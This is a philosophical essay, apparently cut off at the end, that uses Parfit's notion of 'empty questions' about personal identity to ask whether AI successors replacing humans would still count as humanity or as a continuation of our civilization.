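# Is it an empty question whether AI successors would be humanity?

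## What is an empty question?

AI successors are AI systems that take humanity's place, whether or not any humans remain. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this could begin, with AI systems gradually displacing people from the economy, culture and the state. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson calls such systems our "artificial descendants". Someone who knew everything that would happen in that future could still ask whether the successors would be humanity in another form or something that had replaced it.

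The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) worked for decades on a similar question about individual people: is this later person the same person as that earlier one? He argued that anyone who already knew every physical and psychological link between the two would learn nothing more about what happened from a yes or a no. He called questions of this kind empty. On his considered view, many empty questions have good answers, even though the word "empty" suggests that nobody can answer them.

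### Two kinds of sameness

Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls. Philosophers call them qualitatively identical but not numerically identical, because numerical identity means being one and the same thing. If someone paints one of the balls red, it is no longer qualitatively identical to its earlier self, but it is still the same ball. Parfit uses this example in his 1995 essay *The Unimportance of Identity* to clear up a common ambiguity. People who say "since her accident she is no longer the same person" mean that she is numerically the same person but her character has changed. Similarly, a man may expect to be a different person after his marriage and still expect to be alive. When people wonder whether they will survive something, they are wondering about numerical identity.

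Parfit's standard example for separating the two is a machine called the Teletransporter. It destroys a traveller's body on Earth while recording the exact state of every cell, then radios the record to Mars, where another machine builds a perfect copy out of new matter. The person who wakes up on Mars seems to remember the traveller's whole life. Some people think the traveller has made a very fast journey, while others think the traveller has died and the person on Mars is a mere replica.

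The two camps can agree on every detail of what the machines do, but they differ over the criterion of personal identity, the relation that makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. On a physical criterion, identity requires unbroken bodily continuity, which the machines interrupt. On a psychological criterion, it requires continuity of memory, intention and character. John Locke held an early version of the psychological criterion, on which anyone conscious of a past life in another body would be the person who lived it.

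### Reductionism and the further fact

Reductionism is the view that identity over time just consists in continuity facts, meaning all the causal, cultural and psychological links between an earlier and a later person, group or civilization. For a single person, these are mostly facts about a body, a brain, memories, intentions and character. Both criteria above are Reductionist, since each picks out some of these links and adds nothing to them. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, also requires that the links can be described without assuming that the earlier and later person are the same, because the account would otherwise be circular. Memory seems to fail this requirement, because people can remember only their own experiences. Parfit therefore replaces it with quasi-memory, which is an apparent memory caused in the right way by an experience that somebody had, whether or not that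 was the person who now seems to remember it.

The rival view is that identity involves a further fact, beyond all the continuity facts. In its best-known version, each person is a soul, or Cartesian Ego (after René Descartes), a purely mental thing whose existence is all or nothing. A weaker version includes no such entity, only the claim that being the same person is something more than the continuities.

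Parfit thought the soul version made sense and might have been true. He imagined a Japanese woman who seems to remember living as a Celtic warrior in the Bronze Age and says where the warrior buried a bracelet shaped like two fighting dragons. Archaeologists then find the bracelet there, in ground undisturbed for two thousand years. If most people alive could produce reports like hers, something other than the brain would have to be carrying memories from life to life. There is no such evidence, and much evidence ties memory and character to the brain. Parfit objected to the thinner version because, without a separate entity, its defenders cannot say what the further fact would consist in.

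Much depends on the phrase "just consists in", which Parfit illustrates most simply with a copse. Someone knows that several trees are growing together on a hill. She then learns that, because of this, there is a copse on the hill. She has learned how the word "copse" is used, but nothing new about the trees. It doesn't follow that copses are unreal, or that a thing is identical to what it consists in. A bronze statue just consists in a lump of bronze, but melting it down destroys the statue and leaves the lump, so the two are not identical. Still, the statue has no existence apart from the bronze. Parfit holds that persons are like this, as most people already believe nations are.

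### The club and the audio system

*Reasons and Persons* defines an empty question using the example of a club. The members meet regularly for several years, then stop. Some years later, a few of them form a club with the same name and rules. Have they revived the old club, or started a new one exactly like it? The old club might have had a rule for or against reconvening after a lapse, which could settle the question. But suppose it had neither, no legal fact bears on the matter, and the members themselves would not favour either answer. Then "this is the same club" is neither true nor false.

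Anyone who knows which people met, when they met and what rules they followed knows everything there is to know about this case, which is why it puzzles no one. Parfit calls a question "empty" when this is true of it. Someone who knows the full truth about what happens can leave an empty question unanswered, because its possible answers are only different descriptions of the same events.

In the 1995 essay, Parfit makes the point with a question that looks more factual. He imagines replacing some components of his audio system, keeping the rest, and asking whether he still has one and the same system. He already knows which parts he replaced and which he kept, so he has nothing left to find out. He says it would be clearer to ask whether it would be correct to call this the same system. The law might need a ruling, and lawyers could agree to count the system as the same so long as the new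 parts cost less than half the original price. They would be deciding how to speak, not discovering a further fact about the system.

### The two spectra

Few people resist this view of clubs and stereos, but most strongly resist applying it to themselves. They think, "Either I will wake up tomorrow or I won't, and if someone will be in pain tomorrow, either I will feel that pain or I won't." Parfit devised two series of imaginary operations to test that conviction.

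The Physical Spectrum is a series of imagined cases in which surgeons replace some proportion of a patient's cells with exact duplicates in a single operation. The proportion ranges from none to all, and replacing all of them amounts to Teletransportation. In every case, the resulting person is just like the patient in mind and body. In *A Response*, Parfit notes that scientists had already begun to transplant cells from one mammal's brain to another's. He expected that most of the cases would always be impossible, but only for technical reasons.

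Someone who regards the person at the far end as a mere replica, and who also insists that the question always has a yes-or-no answer, must believe that the patient would survive the replacement of a certain set of cells, but that if the surgeons replaced just a few more, the patient would die and somebody else would wake up with the patient's memories. It is hard to believe that a few cells could make the difference between life and death, especially when their replacements are perfect copies.

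Nobody could ever find the line, either. Suppose a volunteer agrees to have half of themselves replaced and then report what happened. The person who wakes up would be inclined to report having survived, but so would a replica with all the same memories, so the report would not show whether the volunteer had survived. The same is true of every other percentage. Because we know this in advance, we would learn nothing by performing the operations, so it does not matter that they are imaginary.

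In the Physical Spectrum, one can avoid drawing a sharp line by saying that the patient survives in every case, even at the far end, because the psychological continuity is complete throughout. The Combined Spectrum rules out this answer. In it, the surgeons base the new cells on a record of the film star Greta Garbo's cells, taken when she was thirty, instead of duplicating the patient's own. After the smallest operation, the patient has a few apparent memories of Garbo's life, enjoys acting for the first time, and has eyes a little more like hers. Larger operations leave less of the patient. At the far end, the surgeons destroy the patient's body and make a replica of Garbo from new matter, and no one can plausibly say that the patient survives that. Anyone who demands a yes or a no in every case must therefore draw a sharp line between two operations that differ by a few cells and one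 small psychological change. Somewhere along the spectrum, there would be a first person who denied being the patient, but Parfit sees no reason to trust that denial any more than the earlier claims to be the patient.

If souls carried people's memories and characters, surgeons might replace cell after cell with no effect and then, at some critical point, find a completely different person in the bed. There would be a line between the two people, and experiments could locate it. The evidence is against this, since psychological connections seem able to weaken by any amount.

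The philosopher Anthony Brueckner pointed out that if no single sharp line can divide the spectrum into survival and death, it is hard to see how there can be two, one where survival stops being definite and another where death becomes definite. Parfit (1993), in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, concedes that he does not know how to solve this problem, but adds that it cannot show that there are no borderline cases. The same problem arises for "heap", where one can ask for the last grain whose removal leaves something that is definitely a heap, so it gives no special support to the idea that persons, unlike heaps, have hidden boundaries in nature.

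### Three claims about one question

About the cases in the middle of the spectrum the 1995 essay makes three claims, and it is worth keeping them apart:

- The question whether the resulting person would be the patient has no answer. It is neither true nor false.
- The question is empty. Even without an answer, one could know the full truth about what happened.
- The question is not about different possibilities. There is a single course of events, and people are only choosing between descriptions of it.

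The claim about descriptions explains the other two. If surviving and being replaced by a lookalike were two different possibilities, one of them would have to be what happened, and a person who couldn't say which would be ignorant of something important. If there is only one possibility, there is nothing of that kind to be ignorant of, and the question lacks an answer only because speakers have not settled which words to use. Parfit presses the point by asking how the two supposed possibilities would differ. Saying that in one of them the patient can expect to wake up doesn't help, because that only restates that the person who wakes will be the patient. A soul would make a difference, and so would a bomb that might or might not destroy the patient's brain overnight. But anyone who knows which operation the surgeons will perform already knows all the facts of that sort.

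Saying that the question has no answer does not mean that the later person would be partly the patient. Richard Swinburne, a philosopher who believes in souls, suggested that on a Reductionist view a future pain might be partly mine. Parfit agreed with him that this makes no sense and denied having meant it. Olson (2015), in *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings*, adds that although the middle cases have no straight yes or no, "neither definitely me nor definitely not me" is itself a correct reply, just as "neither definitely raining nor definitely not raining" may be the right thing to say about the weather.

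In *Criteria of personal identity and the limits of conceptual analysis*, Sider (2001) explains how a question about personal identity could lack a yes-or-no answer. Sider argues that talk of persons has at least two candidate meanings: on one, a person goes where the body goes, and on the other, a person goes where the mental life goes. What a word means depends on how well a candidate fits the way people use the word and how natural a division in the world it marks. If two candidates tie for the best combined score, no fact settles which of them speakers mean. Usage does seem tied, since the same mourners will say that Grandpa is gone and that Grandpa is there in the casket. But Sider also describes a picture of the world on which the tie could not arise: persons are enduring things without temporal parts, they last about as long as people ordinarily suppose, and no two things are ever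 in the same place at once. Then the word has only one thing to pick out in the vicinity of each person. So the claim that there is no answer depends on what sorts of objects exist as well as on how loosely people talk.

This claim can also fail while the other two hold. Some philosophers of vagueness think that even "heap" has an exact cutoff, which usage fixes in a way too complex for anyone to trace. If they are right, a Reductionist should expect "same person" to have one too, and the patient's question has an answer at every point of the spectrum, though nobody will ever know it. But they would be ignorant only of where the phrase "same person" applies. They could still know everything that happens on the operating table.

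A question can be empty and still have an answer. Showing this doesn't require a contested theory of vagueness, because Parfit himself says that in nearly all actual cases the question of whether someone is the same person has an answer. For example, the woman at breakfast is the woman who went to bed last night. But given all the facts about her body, brain and mind through the night, her being the same woman is not one more event that might have failed to take place. It is correct to call her the same woman in the way that it is correct to call a group of trees a copse. Someone who had all those facts and, implausibly, still didn't know the answer would be ignorant only about language. The question is empty because someone who already has the continuity facts would learn nothing more about the world from the answer.

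A question is empty only if we already know the other facts. Patients who ask whether they are about to die usually don't. They want to know what will happen to their brains, so their question is a factual one. Sometimes the missing facts lie outside the case. Parfit imagines seeing something strange happen to an unknown animal and wondering whether it has survived or reproduced. An observer might know every detail of the process and still not know the answer, because it depends on whether the process is part of that kind of animal's natural development, which biologists may not have discovered yet. Parfit thinks his own cases avoid this complication because they all involve artificial intervention.

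### Can an empty question have a correct answer?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a case called My Division. Surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body, and two people wake up, each with his memories and character. Is he one of them, the other, both, or neither? Parfit calls the question empty, but he also says that "neither" is the best description and that one can therefore claim it as the answer. Dorr (2006), in *Questions on Parfit, chapters 12 and 13*, a sheet for students in a metaphysics course, asks how an empty question can have a right answer. Brueckner objected that if a question is empty, all its possible answers are neither true nor false, so none can be truer than another.

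Parfit concedes in his reply that he had not meant "true" by "best". He says that our existing concept of a person does not settle the case, and that "neither" is only the most convenient way to extend it. Picking one of the two resulting people would be arbitrary, and saying that the original person is both would either break the logic of identity or distort the concept of a person. So on his own later account, My Division is not an example of an empty question with a true answer.

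A question can be empty and still have a true answer. "Is there a copse on the hill?" has a true answer, but a person who knows all about the trees and has never met the word "copse" is not missing anything about the hill. Brueckner's objection works only if an empty question is by definition one whose answers are neither true nor false. Parfit's definition concerns what an answer adds to our knowledge.

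Parfit defines an empty question the same way in *Reasons and Persons* and in his 1995 essay, but the essay applies the term to personal identity more broadly. The book already ties emptiness to what one can know without an answer, and it already allows for two sorts of empty question, those with an answer and those without. But it says that questions about personal identity would be empty only "in some cases", and that in other cases a Reductionist may say that the answers are different possibilities. The essay drops this restriction and says that, once the other facts are known, questions about identity are in all cases merely questions about language.

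The later version fits Reductionism better. If a person's survival just consists in the continuities, this is as true on an uneventful night at home as in the middle of the Combined Spectrum, and it would be odd for the easy cases to contain an extra possibility that the hard ones lack. The hard cases are useful because they make people notice what they believe. Someone who has heard all about the cells and the memories in a hard case, and still feels that a fact is missing, is not yet a Reductionist about ordinary cases either.

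Some of the literature still uses "empty" in the narrower sense. Suikkanen, in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, summarises the early view as holding that some identity questions are empty and have no meaningful answers. That fits the middle of the spectra, where any answer would be arbitrary, but it is too narrow as a definition of "empty".

Dorr raises the worry that a wide definition makes most philosophical questions empty. Philosophers still argue about the Ship of Theseus, which sailors rebuild plank by plank, even though everyone is a Reductionist about ships. Part of Parfit's answer is that the facts must be very closely related for a question to be empty. Someone who knew how every particle in a person's body moved, and who understood all the words, still could not work out everything relevant about that person, so questions about people are not empty relative to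 physics. Parfit also insists that whether an injured creature is in pain is not an empty question, even for someone who knows all about its behaviour and nerves.

He also allows that some questions about concepts are worth discussing. He thinks the questions about his spectra are trivial, "merely verbal", but that judgement does not follow from the definition. A philosopher can grant that the question about the ship is empty and still argue about which answer best fits the concept of a ship. Dorr imagines a sea captain who cares a great deal about keeping the same ship, and for whom the outcome of that argument would matter in practice. Whether the captain would be making a mistake depends on what it is reasonable to care about, and we cannot infer that from the fact that the question is empty.

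## What is meant by "humanity", and could AI successors belong to it?

People who ask whether AI successors would be humanity may have any of three questions in mind, whereas Dorr's sea captain, who asks whether this is still the same ship, has only one. The first question, about membership, is whether each of these systems would be a human being. The second is whether their civilization would be ours at a later stage of its history or a different one that came after it. The third, about personal survival, is whether anyone who is alive now would still be alive.

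Humanity could survive in one of these senses but not in another. Everyone now alive will probably have died within two centuries, and nobody thinks that this alone would end humanity. The philosopher Johann Frick has imagined successive human generations that each start from nothing, not knowing that anyone lived before them. They are all human beings, but it is doubtful that they share a civilization with us, or even with the generation before their own. If people could upload their minds to computers, some of those now alive might survive in a world with no human organisms. And AI systems that had learned from human writing might take over the universities, courts and laboratories and run them much as before. There would then be a case for calling it the same civilization, although none of its members would be human beings and no one from our time would be left.

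Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, chose human extinction as their subject partly because they thought it concrete and easy to agree on. They still had to leave out several debates, including "What constitutes a human?" They did not say whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but digital emulations of human minds kept running, because they suspected that most present-day safety work would look much the same either way.

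### Definitions of humanity and of its extinction

The simplest definition of humanity is all living members of *Homo sapiens*. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define human extinction as the disappearance of all these members. They distinguish this from humans permanently losing influence over where civilization goes, which could happen while people lived on in comfort. On this definition, if no people are left, humanity is extinct whatever its AI successors are like, even if they think and govern well.

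In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns doubts that most people would mean only this by the word if pressed. She describes three futures in which humans still exist. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive and have children but cannot rebuild the population. In the second, a virus takes away people's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science. In the third, everybody lives a wretched life, for instance under a totalitarian world government. She thinks humanity would be over in all three, so the word must cover some of what humans can do and enjoy as well as the humans themselves.

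One could go further and define humanity by those abilities and achievements alone, in which case it could continue without any humans. Some well-known writers on existential risk accept this. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life" because he sees no reason to think the biological concept of a species matches what we should value. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord says he writes about humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and can decide to do what is best. He adds that if we "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", his term "humanity" should include them.

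Ord's wording requires the newcomers to be moral agents and to come from us. *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, a post written for the organisation Convergence Analysis, explains why the condition about origins is needed. Taken literally, Bostrom's phrase would cover an intelligent species that evolved on Earth long after humans had died out. Bostrom has written that the fate of such a species would not strictly be part of humanity's future. The post therefore refers to humanity or its "descendants". An AI system that people built could be a descendant in this loose sense, unlike an intelligent species that evolved from crows.

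Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, takes a similar view of the stakes without stretching the word. She considers defining an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species and rejects the idea. If our descendants evolved so far that biologists counted them as a new species, that would not in itself be cause for concern. If AI replaced *Homo sapiens*, that need not be a catastrophe either "from the impartial point of view", provided the AI had the two properties that make humans special, which she takes to be intelligence and sentience. Of the definitions based on extinction, she prefers one that speaks of the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. (It has to be premature because the heat death of the universe will finish everyone off eventually.)

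Greaves goes further in a footnote, where she says that even AI that felt nothing could replace us without catastrophe if it went on to create large numbers of other beings whose lives went well. It would be strange to call those beings humanity, but she doesn't need to, because her test is how much well-being the future contains. Whether AI successors belong to humanity therefore hardly matters for Greaves, whereas Ord widens the term to include them.

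Finneron-Burns argues that AI successors would not belong to humanity. She uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. From the cosmic point of view, it may not matter whether humans or robots do the science and write the music, but it might matter to us, because we feel kinship with our own kind. She concludes that humanity is "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". This definition excludes uploaded minds, as well as AI systems that could do everything humans do. On her account, intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction.

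It is hard to find a fact about the future on which Finneron-Burns and Ord must disagree. They could accept the same detailed forecast of machines replacing humans, and Ord would say that humanity had continued while Finneron-Burns would say that it had ended. Both also chose their definitions partly on the basis of what is valuable. Ord includes new moral agents because he values moral agency, and Finneron-Burns requires human bodies because she thinks people value them. That is a reasonable way to define a term, but neither definition gives someone who is undecided about AI replacement a new reason to favor or oppose it.

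Defining "humanity" to include value also has odd results. If flourishing is part of what humanity is, then humanity ends when everyone becomes miserable, and presumably starts again if the government falls and life improves, even though the same people are there throughout. The case is much like that of the club that stopped meeting, because anyone who knew how those people lived would know what was wrong with their world, whether or not they called it the end of humanity.

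### Organisms or minds

In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* (*Philosophy of AI*), Sauchelli first asks what kind of thing each of us is, and then which future beings could be things of that kind. He assumes that "humanity", "we" and "us" all refer to the same entities, and he takes "we" to mean all of us added together, not a structured social object. His question is therefore only about membership, since on this view there is no separate civilization whose identity could be in doubt.

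He compares two theories. According to animalism, each of us is a biological organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. Some animalists think the organism has to be alive, so we stop existing when we die, while others think a corpse is still one of us. On both views, an organism can remain the same one even if all its matter is replaced, so long as its internal organisation is continuous enough.

On the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self. Many people think that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, and your mental life went with it, you would have changed bodies. Machines might also keep an organism alive after its mind had gone for good. If minds and organisms can be separated in these ways, they are different things, and supporters of this approach say we are the minds. They disagree about which mental states count, how much of them must continue from day to day,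 and what must cause them to continue.

Writers on existential risk want a sense of "us" that includes some of our descendants but excludes dangerous AI, and neither theory yet provides one. Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage changes our descendants so much that future biologists rightly class them as a new species. They still speak some of our languages, enjoy most of our culture and improve on our technology. He suspects that at least some of these writers would not call this extinction. To capture this idea, he defines a property, H, which belongs to any member of *Homo sapiens* and to any other biological organism properly related to *Homo sapiens*. The relation is partly one of ancestry, but it may also require that the later organisms keep what they need to appreciate and develop our culture.

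Supporters of the psychological approach can agree that we all have H now, but many of them think we could lose it and still exist, as we might if our minds continued in a computer. A transhumanist who hopes for that cannot also say that humanity is extinct once nothing has H. Other supporters think that minds like ours need a biological nervous system, and they could amend H to mention one. Even then, biology would matter only because the laws of nature happen to make our minds depend on it. The approach also implies a surprising existential risk. If we persist through our memories, an event that broke the causal chains behind everyone's memories could wipe us out without harming anyone's body.

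Animalists who want to count a descendant species among us have to change their theory. They could say that to be one of us is to be a living organism of some species properly related to *Homo sapiens*, a view Sauchelli calls H-animalism. He leaves open whether it is plausible, since belonging to one of an open-ended list of species seems unlikely to be anybody's nature. Suppose also that people on a ruined Earth could keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with non-biological parts. An H-animalist must say that this would be our extinction, even if the procedure succeeded and the people later went back to biological bodies. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree, and that the psychological approach suits them better.

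On both forms of animalism, a non-biological system cannot be one of us, however intelligent it is. On the psychological approach, the answer depends on what minds require. If consciousness needs living tissue, then only an AI with the right biological parts could qualify, which is not the kind of AI people usually worry about. If functionalism is true, and mental states depend on what a system does and not on what it is made of, then AI systems with consciousness and the right mental continuity might count as some of us. In that case, we might not have died out even if only they remained. How bad that outcome was would depend largely on how it came about. For example, the AI systems might have tried to save *Homo sapiens* from an environmental disaster and failed.

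The functionalist answer needs care because being the same kind of thing as a person is different from being that person. A neighbour who outlives you is a mind, as you are, but you do not live on in your neighbour. Similarly, whether AI successors were minds like ours would bear on whether they belonged to humanity, but everyone now alive could still have died. The test also seems too broad. If being one of us takes only consciousness, with memories, plans and a character that hold together over time, then intelligent aliens who had never heard of Earth would be some of us too. Excluding them requires a condition about origins, like Ord's, and the psychological approach does not supply one.

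Sauchelli rejects Finneron-Burns's requirement that members of humanity have human bodies. Kinship might matter to us, he argues, but it cannot properly guide choices between policies unless there is a strong enough reason why it should matter. This is a fair objection to anyone who uses kinship to justify a policy. It is a weaker objection to a definition meant to reflect what people care about, since whether they are right to favour their own kind is a separate question.

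He does not argue for either theory of what we are, but he doubts that AI systems, at least current ones, could be some of us. He is not yet convinced that the laws of nature allow digital systems to have phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, of the kind he thinks characterises us. Such systems might still deserve moral recognition, as some animals do without belonging to humanity.

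### Species as kinds and species as lineages

Animalism and the property H both depend on the idea of a species, and philosophers of biology disagree about what a species is. On the older view, a species is a natural kind, like gold, and every member has an underlying nature that makes it a member and that nothing else has. But organisms of one species vary a great deal, in their genes as well as their looks. *Biological Essentialism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that this variation led many biologists and philosophers to doubt that the members of a species need to share any internal property that only they have.

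From the 1970s another view took over, that species are individuals, and according to Brigandt, in *Biological Species*, it is still dominant, at least among biologists. "Individual" here means a particular thing with a location, a beginning and an end, rather than a single organism. The biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is an individual in this sense, a lineage held together by descent. Organisms are parts of it, roughly as cells are parts of a body. Devitt (2018), in *Historical Biological Essentialism*, quotes the philosopher Samir Okasha's description of a species on this view as a chunk of "the genealogical nexus".

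If being human depends on ancestry, no set of traits makes a creature human. A creature on a distant planet that matched us gene for gene would not be human, because it would have no place in our family tree. A baby born to human parents would be human however unusual its genome. Ghiselin drew this conclusion in the subtitle of *Species are individuals* (1987), where he calls human nature a "metaphysical delusion".

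Michael Devitt thinks the consensus is wrong. In *Resurrecting Biological Essentialism* (2008), he argues that biologists' generalisations about how the members of a species are built and behave need explaining, and that the explanation has to mention something inside the organisms. For example, knowing a tiger's ancestry does not tell us how something inside the tiger produces its stripes. In *Biological Essentialism* (2023), Devitt therefore holds that each species has an essence that is partly intrinsic, and probably largely genetic. He agrees with his opponents that the essence is also partly historical. An organism belongs to a species because of its inner nature and because organisms of one such nature evolved into organisms of another until they reached that species. Devitt also holds that an organism belongs to its species essentially, so nothing could be you without being human.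 This fits the view of those animalists who say that we are essentially human organisms.

Both schools appear to exclude a system running on chips in a data centre from the human species. It has no human genome and no human parents, so on Devitt's view it lacks both parts of the essence. On Ghiselin and Hull's view, it lies outside the human lineage. Hanson's phrase "artificial descendants" does not place it in that lineage, because a biological lineage is formed by reproduction. Much of what a language model contains comes from people, but the same is true of an encyclopedia. Even literal descent would not be enough, since birds descend from dinosaurs but no bird belongs to the same species as its dinosaur ancestors. At most, descent would make AI systems a successor species of the kind Sauchelli's H was meant to include, but H is open only to organisms.

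### Bodies, ancestry and anything more

Suppose the successors are not human beings. Someone who learns this, already knowing that they run on silicon and that engineers built them, learns how the term "human being" applies, much as the person on the hill learned about the word "copse". Both schools in the philosophy of biology can accept this. Devitt holds that an organism belongs to its species because of its inner constitution and its history, while his opponents hold that it belongs because of its history alone. On both views, being human consists in facts about bodies and ancestry, and someone who knows all those facts is not missing another one. So the question has a true answer and is still empty, which Parfit allows.

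Parfit (1999) writes in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes* that perhaps there could not be a human being who had no parents. If so, the replica that the Teletransporter builds on Mars is not a human being, since a machine made it. But a parentless thing could still be "relevantly like" a human being, and the replica has the same kinds of cells, thoughts and feelings as the rest of us. A biologist who ruled that it was not human because of its ancestry would not have found anything missing in it. AI successors might differ from us far more than the replica does, in body and perhaps in mind, but we can list those differences without using the word "human".

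Parfit can therefore accept much of what the animalist says. In the same essay he says it is acceptable to claim that we are essentially human beings, and that "person", like "child" and "chrysalis", names only a phase of a thing's existence. If so, an AI system could be a person without being the kind of thing we are. He thinks such disagreements are less important if, as he believes, identity is not what matters.

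Natural kinds raise one complication, because the answer may depend on facts that nobody has discovered yet, as with Parfit's unknown animal. Parfit accepts that this could also happen with people, if persons are human beings and human beings are a natural kind. If people spun cocoons at the age of 150 and winged creatures came out, whether each creature was the same human being as before would depend on whether this was a normal stage of human development.

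Parfit sets this complication aside in his own cases because they all involve artificial intervention. The same reason applies to AI that engineers build, since no discovery about human biology could show that such AI is the adult form of our species.

The line between natural and artificial is arguably less firm for an animal that makes tools. Perhaps species that develop technology regularly build their own successors, and this is part of their development, as making a cocoon is part of a moth's. Calling AI systems our descendants suggests this. If it were true, we would need to know how technological species develop, as well as everything about our own case, but once we knew all that, we would have nothing left to discover by asking whether the outcome was human. The complication about natural kinds is therefore a reason to look beyond our own case before calling the question empty, but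 not a reason to believe in a fact about humanity over and above all the others.

Sauchelli's doubt about machine consciousness is different, because whether the successors feel anything is a factual question, just as it is a factual question whether Parfit's injured creature is in pain. Some versions of the psychological approach require consciousness. On those versions, the question of membership stays partly factual until people know whether the successors are conscious. If people knew that, and also what the successors remembered, what they cared about and where they had come from, they would only have to decide whether to call them "us".

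## Does Parfit's argument carry over from a person to humanity?

A civilization can outlive all its members and take in new ones. So even if AI successors would not be human beings, their society might still be a later stage of ours, or a different society that came after it. Parfit applied his argument to persons, but he explained it by comparing persons with nations, and a civilization is much more like a nation than a person.

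Parfit says that knowing what large numbers of people did and said is enough to know a nation's history. Between 1780 and 1880, for example, France had kings, emperors and three republics. Someone who knew every vote, battle, marriage and schoolbook of those years could still ask whether the France of 1880 was the same nation as the France of 1780, but the question would not be about a further event. France is distinct from its people and territory but does not exist apart from them, just as a statue is distinct from its bronze but does not exist apart from it.

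The comparison goes back to the eighteenth century, when the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of personal identity*, likened the mind to a republic. A republic can remain the same while its citizens are replaced and its laws and even its constitution change, just as a person can remain the same while their character and ideas change. Hume took a harsher view of this sameness than Parfit. He thought that, strictly speaking, adding or removing even a small part destroys a thing's identity, and that we overlook this because the mind passes so easily from one stage to the next. But he viewed disputed cases much as Parfit did. He thought that the links between earlier and later stages weaken by tiny degrees and that no standard fixes the point at which they stop amounting to identity. Disputes about that point are therefore "merely verbal", except where people have imagined some hidden principle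 that holds the parts together.

Both philosophers start with nations, where the view is easy to accept, and then try to extend it to persons, where it is hard to accept. An argument about humanity needs only the view about nations.

### The argument in steps

For a civilization, the argument runs like this:

1. A civilization's continued existence just consists in continuity facts: who lived, what they did, said, made and taught, and how each generation shaped the next.
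2. This is still true when some or all of those who act, speak and teach are AI systems.
3. If one fact just consists in others, as the existence of a copse consists in trees growing together, then someone who knows those other facts and understands the words learns nothing more about what happens on hearing the first fact stated.
4. Therefore, someone who knew all the continuity facts linking our civilization to that of AI successors would learn nothing more about what happens on hearing that the two are the same, or that they are different. For that person, the question would be empty.

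The second premise is not in Parfit, who writes about what people did and said. It would fail if AI systems introduced some new fact about the civilization as a whole, beyond the facts about its members and their dealings. It is hard to see what that fact could be. When computers took over bookkeeping at banks, the way banks worked changed a great deal, but nobody thinks the banks gained or lost some extra ingredient that made them the same banks. AI systems may differ from people in a way that matters enormously, for example by feeling nothing, but that would be another fact about the civilization's members.

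The list has to describe acts, words, beliefs and feelings, because a record of how every atom on Earth moved would not show a reader who taught what to whom.

### Why the argument is easier for humanity

Most people resist Parfit's conclusion when it is applied to themselves. But Parfit (1982) points out in *Personal Identity and Rationality* that Reductionists about persons and their opponents agree about nations. Both accept that a nation's survival consists in demographic, territorial, cultural and political continuities, all of which are partly matters of degree. When these continuities only partly hold, there may be no answer to whether the same nation still exists, and neither side finds this puzzling.

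A person can reject Parfit's view of people and still accept the argument about humanity. Someone who believes that each person has a soul will want the list of facts to include which souls lived when, but adding those facts does not give humanity a soul of its own.

The personal case is so hard because each of us is convinced that either I will feel tomorrow's pain or I won't. That conviction is also missing in the case of humanity, just as nobody expects to have the experiences of the Roman Empire. Individual Romans could fear for themselves and for Rome, but Rome was not a further subject whose own experience could continue or end.

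In *What is a Nation?*, a lecture given at the Sorbonne in 1882, the French historian Ernest Renan calls a nation "a soul, a spiritual principle". This seems to imply a further fact about nations, but he explains that the soul consists of a shared legacy of memories and a present wish to go on living together. He calls a nation's existence "a daily plebiscite", and he is pleased to have driven metaphysical abstractions out of politics. A nationalist who means something more by a people's eternal spirit has to say what else it is, just as believers in a further fact about persons do.

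Some philosophers doubt that nations exist at all. They hold that we cannot refer to a thing unless its criterion of identity gives a definite answer in every conceivable case. No criterion does that for nations, so on this view, as Parfit notes, "France" refers to nothing. Parfit thinks it more sensible to say that France exists and Ruritania, a fictional kingdom, does not. If these philosophers are right, our civilization does not exist either, only people and what they do. The argument would then be about something that does not exist, but the future would be no harder to know.

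Unlike a nation, humanity has no border, no government, no register of members and no neighbours to recognise it. These differences seem to help the argument. A nation's laws may determine what happens to it after a conquest or a union, much as a club's rules may determine whether it can reconvene after a lapse. Humanity has no such laws, so there is less to settle the hard cases.

### A hundred and one civilizations

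Imagine 101 civilizations, numbered from 0 to 100, that might exist on Earth three hundred years from now. They are alternatives, not stages in a single history, so at most one of them will come about.

Case 0 is ordinary generational change. Everyone now alive has died, and their descendants speak somewhat different languages, have dropped some of our customs and find some of our opinions shocking, as we find some opinions from 1700 shocking. In case *n*, *n* per cent of the minds are artificial, and AI systems fill *n* per cent of the social roles, such as teacher, judge, engineer and priest. The culture and values inherited from us have diminished in proportion. In case 100, all the minds are artificial and nothing human has been passed on.

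The percentages are stipulations, because nobody knows how to count minds when one program can run in a thousand copies, or how to weigh folk songs against a legal code. The argument requires only that there can be more or less of each kind of link, and that neighbouring cases differ very little.

Population and culture change together for the same reason that Parfit changed body and mind together in the Combined Spectrum. If only the minds became artificial, someone could say that our civilization survives in every case because its laws, stories and sciences continue. If only the culture vanished, someone could say that it survives because the people are still human. Neither answer is available at the far end of a spectrum in which both change.

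Case 0 has the same civilization throughout by any ordinary standard, because civilizations have always continued this way. The only people who must disagree are those who think a group lasts only as long as its membership stays the same. *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change* (Lasagni 2022) describes a family of theories that tend this way, along with refinements that allow members to come and go. On the strict version, a civilization ends whenever a baby is born. Anyone who accepts that has no special reason to worry about AI, since ordinary births already end civilizations.

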